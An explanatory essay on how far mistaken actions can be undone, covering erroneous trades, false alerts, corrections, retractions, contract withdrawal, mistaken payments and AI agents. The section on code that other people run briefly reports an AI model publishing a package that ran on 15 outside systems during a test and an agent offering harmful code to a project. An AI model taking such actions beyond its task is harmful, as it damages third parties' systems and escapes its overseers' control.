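The new rules faced a large test on 1 August 2012. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all US share trading, had been installing new software in stages since 27 July but had missed one of the eight servers that sent out its orders. That day, the missed server ran old code that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owing $3.15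 billion of shares in the other 74, which it had sold without owning them.

Knight's trades moved prices a lot. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC noted that some other traders got worse prices than they would have without the error and that others got better ones, and Knight could not correct those prices by closing its positions.

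The New York Stock Exchange examined unusual trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had risen from $3.50 to $14.76. The exchange cancelled only trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30% away from that day's opening price, according to a notice quoted by NPR. Knight had to trade its way out of the remaining positions and lost over $460 million, or about 7% of their combined value.

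According to CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said that the rules had given the market certainty about which trades the exchanges could cancel. This was an improvement on 2010, but for most of Knight's mistaken trades it meant certainty that they would stand. An ordinary mistake would not come close to moving a price by the 30% needed for cancellation. With a volatility of 2% and Y = 1, the square-root law implies that a move that large would require an order 225 times the day's volume. No such order could exist, so a trade will normally qualify only if the share is very thinly traded or the market has stopped working properly.

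On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The figure the trader used to check the size would normally have revealed the error, but because a data feed was missing, it showed −58 million, which looked right.

The bank's internal controls stopped most of the basket. But according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges between 08:56 and 09:10, about 24 times the intended amount. An index of continental European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, although the sharp drop lasted only a few minutes. The trader noticed the error at 09:10 and cancelled the rest of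 the order, which prevented further sales but could not recover the shares that others had already bought. The bank lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

While the algorithm was selling, staff on another desk at Citigroup called colleagues and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. They were responsible for monitoring the order, which was large enough to move share prices across a continent, and their system had alerts about it, but they didn't realize that it was causing the fall.

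### Who pays when an AI agent makes the trade

In 2026 several brokers began letting customers connect AI agents that can trade for them. On 27 May, Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, introduced accounts in which a customer's own agent can buy and sell shares. The agent can trade without asking if the customer has turned off prior approval (LexBlog, *Agents at the Gate*, 2026). Robinhood warns that such trading may be hard to stop in real time, and that customers "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

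Robinhood says it does not supervise or audit the agents. It notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. If a trade looks wrong, the company's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve the dispute. That might establish whose mistake it was, but Robinhood does not promise to reverse the trade.

Its competitors have similar terms. A comparison by the consumer-finance site Finder, which Boston 25 News carried, found that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all leave the risk of trading decisions with the customer. The insurance that covers US brokerage accounts pays up to $500,000 when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing, but nothing when an agent buys the wrong share at a solvent broker.

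It is less clear whether these terms will hold. Lawyers and brokers interviewed for *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) thought regulators were unlikely to leave all the blame with customers. In June, a US House committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent places a trade, and Finder found no public reply.

The terms settle only who pays for the customer's own losses, and don't cover other people who traded at a worse price because of a mistaken order. This hardly matters when the order comes from a single small investor. An order for $10,000 of a share that trades $1 billion a day is 0.001% of the volume. At a volatility of 2%, the square-root law gives a price impact of about 0.006%, or 63 cents on the whole order. The true figure is probably lower, because Bucci and colleagues found that the impact of very small orders falls off faster than the square root. An agent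 that labelled such a purchase reversible at a small cost would nearly always be right about the price.

A mistake moves the price more if many agents make it. To estimate how impact fades, Bucci and colleagues combined all the metaorders in a stock on the same day and treated them as one, since earlier research had found that the market responds to the total. If 10,000 customers use agents that misread the same announcement in the same way, and each buys $10,000 of the stock, together they buy $100 million, or 10% of the day's volume. The price then rises by about 0.63%, as it would if one investor bought that amount. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news could plausibly do this, although many would make different trades because their customers' instructions differ.

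If the agents then discover the error together, they will all try to sell at once. Each would have expected its own sale to lower the value of its shares by 63 cents, but the combined selling would lower it by about $63.

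## Messages that people act on

An office manager emails 500 employees to say that their building will be shut on Friday because of a burst pipe, but the pipe is actually in the company's other building. The manager can try to undo the mistake by deleting the email or sending a correction, much as a trader who has bought shares by mistake can sell them. But unlike the trader, who can watch the price, the manager doesn't know who has opened the email, moved a client meeting because of it, or told a visitor not to come.

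### What a deletion or correction can still reach

A sender can fully undo an email by cancelling it before the mail system delivers it. After delivery, each recipient has a copy, and only someone who controls the mailbox can remove it. A company may be able to withdraw an unread email from its own staff, but not from a customer who uses another mail provider.

People who have read a mistaken email need a correction. Deleting the email is not enough and can make matters worse. A reader who remembers only that a building is closing, for example, can no longer check which one, and has no sign that the email was a mistake.

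Some employees will not have believed the email, perhaps because they saw the plumbers arrive at the other building. The rest have to see the correction and believe it. If they have already acted, the correction can only prompt them to undo what they did. An employee who moved a client meeting to Monday can ask to move it back, but the client may have filled the original time. Reversing the email's effects therefore depends on employees reversing many smaller actions, and some of those depend on people outside the company.

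The correction also goes only to the 500 addresses on the original list, so it reaches the visitor only if the employee who passed on the first message passes on the second. On social media, deleting a post usually removes shares that only point to it, but screenshots remain.

Readers can skip some of these stages. They can forward an email after reading only the subject line, or act on one they doubt. Suppose moving a meeting would cost an employee $20, and bringing a client to a locked door would cost $200. Moving the meeting is then worthwhile if the employee thinks there is more than a 10% chance the building will be shut. Even if a correction lowers their estimate from 90% to 20%, they still have reason to move the meeting.

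### How long before somebody acts

A simple model, which is only illustrative, shows how much the number of readers matters. Suppose each of *n* readers acts at a rate of λ per hour, so that a reader who hasn't yet acted has a chance of roughly λ of doing so in the next hour. The chance that nobody has acted after *t* hours is

exp(−*n*λ*t*)

If λ is 0.02 and the correction takes two hours, that chance is about 96% for one reader, 45% for 20 readers, and two in a billion for 500. A manager who wanted a 90% chance of correcting the email before anyone acted would have more than five hours to send the correction with one reader, but 38 seconds with 500.

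The formula concerns the first person to act, who matters most when a single action could do serious harm, as it might have with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. For the office email, the number of people who act matters more. In the model, about 20 of the 500 people have acted after two hours, so a correction at that point would still be in time for the other 480.

With a large audience, it is easier to predict whether anyone has acted on a message. Even if the true rate were only a tenth of the assumed one, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of the 500 readers had acted within two hours. With 20 readers, the same error would change that chance from 55% to 8%. An agent therefore needs a good estimate of the rate mainly for medium-sized audiences.

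The model assumes that readers act independently and at a constant rate, and neither is realistic. Colleagues who sit together copy each other, or one of them spots the mistake and tells the rest. They also share circumstances, so if there is a 50% chance that the whole staff is in a meeting without phones, there is at least a 50% chance that nobody has acted, however many people are on the list.

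If readers acted at a constant rate, 86% would act within 100 hours and nearly everyone would eventually. But perhaps 4% of readers act in the first ten minutes and the rest never do. In that case, about 20 of the 500 would also have acted after two hours, but a correction sent then would prevent nothing. A manager who knew only that 20 people had acted could not tell which case applied.

Forwarding also increases the number of readers. With a fixed audience of ten, the model gives a 67% chance that nobody has acted after two hours. If forwarding doubles the audience every hour, the chance falls to 42%.

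### The missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday, 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones and television stations across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The alert told people to take shelter immediately and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". There was no missile. The agency had been running an exercise that went wrong, according to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

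The agency told the state's governor, David Ige, at 8:09 that the alert was false, but did not announce this on Twitter and Facebook until 8:20. MPR News (2018) reported that Ige shared the announcement at 8:24 and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. The agency sent a correction through the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alarm.

The first correction was therefore much harder to receive than the alert. The alert appeared on people's phones automatically, while the 8:20 announcement reached only those who were following social media or heard from someone who was. Doubting the alert would not have been enough to bring people out of shelter. Even a small remaining chance of an attack was a good reason to stay, since another half-hour inside is a minor inconvenience for most people compared with being outdoors when a missile lands.

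The final correction ended the need to shelter, but it could not undo the fear people had already felt or the failure of their emergency calls. The 911 lines were congested and many calls did not connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. The alert could therefore have harmed someone who never saw it, such as a person having a heart attack who could not reach 911. Maui Now's *FCC* reported that Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, said false alerts undermine public confidence in the warning system.

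In its report, the regulator blamed both the false alert and the slow correction on Hawaii's failure to adopt reasonable safeguards. The state agency could have seen the value of having a correction ready without predicting how residents would respond. A faster correction would have reduced fear and confusion, although many people would have taken shelter within the first minute or two anyway.

### The hacked Associated Press account

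At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. AP said at 1:12 that the report was false (Associated Press, 2013). Twitter suspended the account about 15 minutes after the false post, by which time users had shared it roughly 4,000 times (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013).

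Share prices fell before the denial came. In three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion of market value and the Dow Jones index fell 0.98%, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The market recovered about as quickly. The S&P 500 closed 1.04% higher that day, according to IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*.

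The $136.5 billion figure is the brief fall in price multiplied by all the shares in the index. Nobody had to pay that amount, because most of the shares did not change hands. An investor who kept their shares throughout lost nothing. But if someone's shares were worth $100,000 and they sold after a fall of 0.98%, they received $980 less than they would have a few minutes earlier, and the buyer gained that amount when the price recovered. The fall was far smaller than those for which exchanges had cancelled trades in 2010 and 2012, so the seller very probably had to accept the loss.

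The price recovered because traders who disbelieved the report could profit by buying from those who believed it, which pushed the price back up. Hawaii had no similar mechanism. Residents who doubted the alert could stay calm, but that did not cancel out their neighbours' fear or reconnect anyone's emergency call.

Newsday reported that some traders blamed the rapid fall and recovery on automatic trading. If many programs sell in response to the same words, they act more like one very large reader than like thousands of independent ones. Gandel (2013) recounts in Fortune that a little less than a year earlier, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that a fake story posted by hackers and repeated by automated accounts would cause a crash. His prediction was close to what happened, but an investor at 1:08 p.m. could not have used it to work out how far prices would fall or when they would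 start to recover.

### What a correction does to belief

People could see that both of these corrections were true, since no missile landed and the White House was still standing. Most corrections can't be confirmed so easily, so they work only if people believe them.

In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a story about a warehouse fire. An early report in the story implied that someone had stored flammable liquids carelessly, and a later one corrected this. Researchers using this method then ask questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Readers often still rely on the corrected information in their answers, even when they remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

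Corrections can still help despite this effect. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, people who read a correction usually rely on the false claim less than people who read only the claim, but often more than people who never saw it.

A false claim's remaining influence after a correction may be small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an average correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had removed the effect entirely. If both groups' answers follow similar bell curves, a randomly chosen person who read a false claim and its correction has about a 53% chance of being more influenced by the claim than a randomly chosen person who read neither. That chance would be 50% if the correction had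 worked perfectly.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, which is encouraging for an agent that notices its own mistake. Corrections were less effective when they were delayed, when the claim had already been repeated, or when it had been attributed to a credible source. The office manager is a credible source on whether the building is open, so the original email may be harder to correct than office gossip. Each employee who forwards the email also repeats the claim.

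Researchers have recently disagreed about whether correcting false claims about science works. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published an analysis that found corrections had no statistically significant success on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this result came from combining measurements of how much a correction reduced belief in a false claim with measurements of how much belief remained afterwards. The analysis counted the reduction as positive and the remaining belief as negative, so a correction that removed half of a false belief could score zero.

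In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) compares this to someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five still to lose gives zero, but the diet clearly had an effect.

In *Reply to*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined measure as a test of whether corrections eliminate false beliefs. They also had a practical reason for using it, since only 28% of the experiments reported both measurements. But they agreed that corrections reduce belief, and put the average reduction at 0.39 standard deviations. Under the same bell-curve assumption, this means a person who saw the correction has about a 61% chance of believing the claim less than a person who saw only the claim.

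Butler and colleagues have the better argument on whether corrections are worth sending, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Chan and Albarracin found signs that experiments in which corrections did little were missing from the published record, which would make the average benefit too high. Simmons objects to averaging the studies at all because they differ so much.

Newer evidence also suggests that a correction can sometimes remove nearly all of false information's effect. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants read something damaging about a person and then a retraction. The false information strongly affected their impressions at first, but after the retraction only one experiment showed any lasting influence, and it was small.

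A correction changes the employee's decision about moving the meeting only if it takes their estimate across the 10% threshold. A drop from 15% to 5% does this, but a much larger drop from 90% to 20% does not. The average change in belief found in the experiments can therefore show that corrections generally help, but not how many people will stop acting on the original message.

### Papers that scientists cite after retraction

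In these experiments, researchers showed the correction to every participant. Scientific journals can't do that when they retract, or formally withdraw, a paper. They can mark or remove their own copy, but other scientists may have downloaded the paper or may know its findings only from another article.

Researchers therefore continue to cite many retracted papers. Of 388 retracted nursing papers that other researchers had cited, 234 received citations after retraction, according to *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*. Almost half of the citations came at least a year after the retraction.

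*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found a similar pattern in research on microRNAs, small molecules that help to control genes. Of 792 retracted papers that had been cited, 621 were cited at least once after retraction, and 238 were cited more times after it than before. The review suggests that retraction did not reduce citations, based partly on the growing total of citations after retraction. But a running total can't fall, so its growth doesn't show whether the papers would have been cited more without the retraction.

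Retraction looks more effective when citations are compared over equal periods. *Continued use of retracted papers* describes an earlier study that counted citations to 250 biomedical papers for the same length of time before and after retraction. Citations fell for 240 of them (96%). Some of the decline might have happened anyway as the papers aged, but age alone is hard to accept as the explanation for so many.

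*Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that the median number of citations fell from four before retraction to one afterwards. The researchers started the second count a year after retraction, to leave out authors who might not have known about it when they wrote. Putting the word "retraction" in a paper's title made no statistically significant difference. This may be because authors who cite a retracted paper are often not looking at the journal's current copy, so they would miss a clearer label there.

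An author may cite a retracted paper to criticise it, so a citation after retraction is not always a failure. A later article that relies on a retracted result does more damage, because its readers may never learn where the result came from. The journal would then have to correct both the original paper and the article that used it.

### Code that other people run

Publishing software is like sending a message, except that a computer may act on the software before anyone reads it. In 2026, a package that an Anthropic model published during a test ran on 15 outside systems before it was removed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a test that year by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the maintainer of a software project refused harmful code offered by an agent. AISI's *Incident Report* identified no resulting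 real-world harm.

Removing the package prevented further installations but did not help the systems that had already run it. The offered code could still be stopped because a person had to approve it before it was added to the project. An agent can often find out before publishing whether such a review is required, though it cannot be sure what the reviewer will decide.

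## Offers, contracts and mistaken payments

A person who offers to sell a car for £5,000 can usually change their mind until the buyer says yes. Contract law often settles in advance which response makes a statement permanent, which should help an agent that has to label an offer before making it. The seller only has to predict whether one buyer will accept, while the office manager with the mistaken email had to think about everything 500 readers might do. However, the response that makes an offer permanent differs between countries, and the other side can often make it without telling anyone.

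### A withdrawal that arrived too late

In October 1879, Van Tienhoven & Co, a firm in Cardiff, offered to sell 1,000 boxes of tinplate to Byrne & Co in New York. The dates, as given in Australian Contract Law's *Byrne v Van Tienhoven*, were:

- 1 October: the seller posts the offer.
- 8 October: the seller posts a second letter, withdrawing the offer.
- 11 October: the offer reaches Byrne, which telegraphs its acceptance the same day.
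- 20 October: the withdrawal reaches Byrne.

The seller refused to deliver. In 1880 the English judge Nathaniel Lindley held that there was a contract, because a withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the person who received the offer. Otherwise, he reasoned, nobody who accepted an offer by post could be sure of having a contract until enough time had passed for any earlier withdrawal to arrive.

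The offer took ten days to cross the Atlantic. A withdrawal travelling at the same speed would have had to leave Cardiff with the offer to reach New York before Byrne accepted. The seller therefore had no time to withdraw the offer by post, but had ten days to do so by telegraph. A telegram sent on 8 October, when the seller changed its mind, would have arrived in time.

The seller wanted to withdraw because the price of tinplate had just risen by 25%, which also made the old price more attractive to a buyer. The event that makes someone want to undo an offer can also make it harder to undo, as with the steel mill whose owner needs to sell when its rivals are short of money.

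A seller can also lose the power to withdraw an offer before hearing from the buyer. In *Henthorn v Fraser* (1892), the English Court of Appeal held that if the parties would have expected a reply by post, an acceptance is complete as soon as the buyer posts it. But according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*, English courts treated an acceptance by telex, an early way of sending typed messages over a wire, as complete when the seller receives it. The seller therefore learns of a telex acceptance when it becomes binding.

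Many international sales between businesses fall under a United Nations convention known as the CISG. Under article 16(1), quoted in CISG-online's *Art. 16 CISG*, a withdrawal must reach the buyer before the buyer sends an acceptance. This rule would have produced the same result in Byrne's case. If the parties have agreed to use email, a withdrawal normally counts as reaching the buyer when it enters the buyer's mail server, even if nobody has read it. An agent can therefore withdraw an offer within seconds, unless the buyer's program has already accepted it, which can happen just as fast.

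### Relying on an offer before accepting it

An offer can become binding even if nobody has accepted it. On 28 July 1955, William Drennan, a building contractor in California, was preparing a bid to build a school, due by 8 p.m. His secretary took 50 to 75 subcontractors' prices by telephone that day. Late in the afternoon, Star Paving offered to do the paving for $7,131.60, the lowest price for that work. Drennan used it in his bid of $317,385, which won.

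The next morning Drennan stopped at Star Paving's office. Before he could accept the offer, an engineer told him the price was a mistake. The company would not do the work for less than $15,000, and he eventually hired another firm for $10,948.60.

Star Paving argued that it had withdrawn its offer in time. In *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court of California agreed that Star Paving and Drennan had not made a contract, but ordered Star Paving to pay the $3,817 difference between its price and what Drennan had to pay another company. Drennan had reasonably relied on Star Paving's price and was bound by his own bid, so the court thought he should at least have a chance to accept the offer after winning the job.

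Star Paving could therefore withdraw its mistaken price only until Drennan submitted his bid, at 8 p.m. at the latest. The company could have known about the deadline, because contractors in the area customarily collected prices on the day they bid, but not whether Drennan would use its price. The mistake also made him more likely to use it. If five similar firms had bid for the paving, each would normally have had about a one-in-five chance of being cheapest, but a firm that accidentally quoted less than half its intended price would almost certainly have been cheapest.

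The outcome also depended on whether other firms' bids gave Drennan reason to suspect an error, in which case he could not have relied on the price. But the highest paving bid in that area was usually 160% above the lowest. If the lowest was $7,131.60, the highest would be about $18,500, so even Star Paving's corrected price of $15,000 would have been within the normal range.

In 1933 a federal appeals court in New York had decided a similar case the other way. The department-store company Gimbel Brothers had offered to supply linoleum for a public building at far too low a price because it had underestimated the amount needed by about half. It telegraphed a withdrawal on the day the offer reached a contractor, but the contractor had already used the price in a bid when the telegram arrived. The court held that Gimbel did not have to supply the linoleum because the contractor had not accepted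 the offer. Many American courts have since followed the California decision instead.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, took a similar view to the California court in its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. The Restatement is an influential summary of US contract law, but it has no legal force until a court adopts its rules. Under section 87(2), as reproduced by H2O, an open collection of legal casebooks, an offer can become binding before it is accepted if the person making it should expect substantial reliance and that reliance occurs. Section 90, which covers promises more generally, can protect a third person who relies on a promise made to somebody else and lets the court limit the remedy, according to H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*.

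These rules make people liable only for reliance they should have expected. An agent could therefore reduce its legal risk by predicting responses as well as a reasonable person would, even if it missed unusual ones. But whoever relied on the offer would still bear the loss from an unusual response, so a label that counted only the agent's legal liability would leave that loss out.

Even natural reliance may have no legal effect if nobody made a promise. Contractors in California often have to name their subcontractors when bidding for public work. In a later case, a subcontractor argued that it had relied on a contractor's use of its price in a winning bid. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument because the contractor had not promised it the job. But the subcontractor could still seek damages under a California law on public works. The court held that this law entitles a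 subcontractor named in the winning bid to do the work, unless the law gives the contractor grounds to replace it. A contractor who relies on a price is also not protected indefinitely, and Drennan would have lost his right to the price if he had delayed accepting it while looking for a better one.

Article 16(2)(b) of the CISG also protects reliance. A seller cannot withdraw an offer if the buyer reasonably treated it as irrevocable and has acted on that basis. A seller might want this because, as Mather explains in *Firm Offers Under the UCC and the CISG*, a buyer who has to spend a lot investigating a deal is unlikely to do so if the seller can withdraw at any moment.

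Reliance can also prevent someone from taking back a refusal. Under New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have adopted to govern sales, a buyer or seller who has announced that they won't perform a contract can change their mind until their next performance is due. They lose this right if the other side has canceled, "materially changed his position", or indicated that it considers the refusal final (New York State Senate, *Retraction of Anticipatory Repudiation*, 2014).

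Suppose a bakery in New York has agreed to buy flour from a mill on 1 April. On 1 March it tells the mill that it no longer wants the flour, and on 10 March it changes its mind. If the mill has written back to say that it considers the contract over, the bakery knows that it is too late. It is also too late if the mill sold the flour to somebody else on 5 March without saying so, but the bakery may not know this until it asks. On 1 March, neither of them could be certain how long the bakery would be able to take back its refusal.

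### Getting a mistaken payment back

In England, someone who pays money by mistake normally has a right to get it back. The recipient can resist the claim to the extent that they have changed their position in good faith, for example by giving some of the money to charity.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, recognised this defence in Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale (1991). A partner in a law firm had stolen from its clients' account and gambled the money at a London casino, which knew nothing of the theft. The firm sued the casino. Because the casino had paid the partner some winnings, it had to return only about £151,000, less than he had staked.

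Lord Goff, one of the judges, explained that spending the money is not enough for the defence, because the recipient might have spent the same amount anyway. Suppose a bank pays £10,000 to the wrong customer, who doesn't notice the mistake. She spends £4,000 on rent she would have paid anyway and £3,000 on a holiday she would not otherwise have taken, and keeps the remaining £3,000. She would probably owe the bank £7,000. If she had known about the mistake when she booked the holiday, she would owe the full £10,000.

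The bank cannot calculate this amount in advance, because it depends on what the customer would have done without the money and what she believed about it. Once the bank tells her about the mistake, further spending will not normally reduce what she owes. An agent that reports a mistaken payment quickly therefore limits its legal loss even if the recipient refuses to cooperate, but it may still lose the money if the recipient goes bankrupt or disappears.

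American courts disagreed about a much larger payment. On 11 August 2020, Citibank was supposed to send about $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent to Revlon, a cosmetics maker. Staff entered the payment incorrectly, three people approved it, and the bank also sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. They relied on a New York rule called *discharge for value*, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed, even if the money was paid by mistake, as long as the creditor didn't know that. Unlike the English defence, this rule applies even if the creditor has done nothing with the money. New York's highest court had adopted it in 1991, partly so that recipients of bank transfers could treat them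 as final.

In February 2021 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled for the lenders. He found that they had believed the payment was genuine until Citibank wrote to them, and he thought it would have been almost irrational to suspect a bank like Citibank of such a huge mistake.

A federal appeals court overturned the trial judge's decision in September 2022. It held that the lenders should have enquired about the payment, because Revlon had not announced an early repayment, was in financial trouble, and its debt traded far below face value. The court also held that the New York rule covered only money already due, and most of the loan was not due until 2023.

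Both decisions concerned what the lenders knew and were owed when the money arrived. Citibank could have checked the loan's due date before sending the payment, but the two courts disagreed about whether that date mattered, so Citibank could not have looked that up. Some lenders had already chosen to return close to $400 million. Citibank's right to the rest remained uncertain for two years, during which Revlon went bankrupt.

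### The bot that sent away its coins

On 22 February 2026, an automated trading program called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small amount of money to a stranger on the social network X who had asked for help with his uncle's medical treatment. It instead sent all 52.43 million of its *memecoins*, cryptocurrency whose popularity depends largely on jokes and online attention. Boston 25 News reported that an OpenAI employee had built the program a few days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

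According to the program's post, quoted by ForkLog (2026), it had meant to send four dollars and had sent a quarter of a million. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the program sent 1,000 times as many coins as intended. These accounts cannot both be right, since a thousandth of $250,000 is $250, not $4. The cause is also uncertain. *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) attributes the error to a crash that erased the program's record of its balance, so that it treated all its coins as a recent purchase.

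The recipient sold the coins within about 15 minutes, according to COIN360 (2026), which valued them at $441,780 when the program sent them. He received only about $50,000 because few people were buying. The price later rose from $0.0038 to $0.011 per coin, which would raise the value of 52.43 million coins from about $199,000 to $577,000.

After the recipient sold the coins, he would have had to buy replacements to send them back. At the later price, these would have cost more than eleven times what he got for the originals, even if buying so many had not pushed the price up further. If he had returned the $50,000, he would have given up everything he made from the transfer, but the program's owner would still have lost most of what the coins had been worth.

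A court might not have solved the problem either. Under English law, for example, the recipient might struggle to show good faith, since he had asked for a small amount and received a fortune. But the owner would have had to find him, work out which country's law applied, and persuade a court to base the repayment on the value of the coins instead of the sale proceeds. The people running the program laughed off the mistake and continued handing out smaller rewards.

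### When a program makes the promise

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, set out on another page, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay when he applied.

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. A correction would have prevented the loss if it had reached him before he bought the tickets.

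In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) mention this case and another in which a businessman's software also quoted wrong prices. He honoured the prices without waiting to be sued. A principal that cares about its customers may therefore treat an agent's promise as binding before the law requires it to.

In Singapore, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine broke a contract by undoing trades. On 19 April 2017, a fault cut its trading programs off from outside prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. Quoine's software then made several customers buy ether from the trading firm B2C2 at about 10 bitcoins per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins.

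Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and restored everyone's balances. US share exchanges had rules for cancelling trades at abnormal prices, but under Quoine's terms a completed order was "irreversible". In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court held by four to one that the cancellation broke the contract.

Quoine argued that the other customers' mistake made the trades void, so the court had to decide what B2C2 had known. B2C2's program had traded without human help, so the majority considered what the programmer knew when he wrote it. He had chosen the extreme price as a fallback for when there was too little market data, without knowing that anyone would trade at it by mistake. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have allowed the cancellation because any sensible trader who saw the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

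Quoine was therefore technically able to reverse the trades but had no right to do so. An agent that judged reversibility only by whether a cancel function worked would have labelled these trades reversible.

Under section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* says that every state except New York has adopted the act, and that AI agents arguably fall within it. New York has its own law on electronic signatures.

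Under Section 10 of the act, someone who makes an error while dealing with another person's program may cancel the result if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Effect of Change or Error*, 2006).

A customer who orders 100 chairs instead of 10 from a website with no confirmation page may be able to cancel if she reports the error and returns the chairs unused, so cancelling depends mostly on her own actions. If her AI agent orders the extra chairs, the section does not clearly help her, because it covers an error made by "the individual". If the website had a confirmation page, she could not use the section to cancel in either case.

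The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. It is a template, with no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, what a program does normally counts as the act of the person using it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this.

Article 8 broadly prevents the other side from relying on a program's action if they knew or should have known that the program's user could not reasonably have expected it. A buyer who sees a new car listed for $1 would therefore have trouble holding the seller to the price. When programs act on both sides, as in the Quoine case, a court may still have to decide whose knowledge counts. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt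 this law and several related ones.

Under a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as monitoring, may fail when AI agents act at great speed and scale. If another program can accept an agent's offer in a fraction of a second, even a principal who watches every message may be too late to withdraw the offer.

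### Labelling an offer or a payment

These rules make labelling easier when an agent can see or control the event that makes an action permanent. Many of them depend on events that it cannot see:

| Action and place | What prevents the undo | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Offer by post, England | the other side accepts before the withdrawal arrives | nothing until the reply arrives |
| Subcontractor's bid, California | the contractor relies on the price in a bid | the deadline, but not whether the contractor used the price |
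| Refusal to perform a sale, New York | the other side cancels, changes its position or treats the refusal as final | what the other side says, but not what it does privately |
| Mistaken payment, England | the recipient changes position in good faith | usually nothing unless the recipient explains |
| Customer's error with a seller's program, most US states | the customer delays reporting it or benefits from the goods | nearly everything, if the agent is the customer |

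Acceptance can be hard to predict even when it is visible. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 offers, prices 20 of them far too low by mistake, and takes an hour to notice each mistake. Within an hour of each offer, buyers accept 10% of the correct offers and 90% of the mistaken ones. The agent could still withdraw the other 884, so it might conclude from its records that offers are reversible about 88% of the time. But it wants to withdraw only the 20 mistaken offers, and just two of those would still be open.

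An agent also has to know which law applies. If it buys from a stranger online, it may not know which country the seller is in, and courts may not have decided how that country's rules apply to AI agents. A lawyer could often give a useful answer about an ordinary offer, but the lawyers for Citibank and the lenders had the full facts and still could not know which court's view would prevail.

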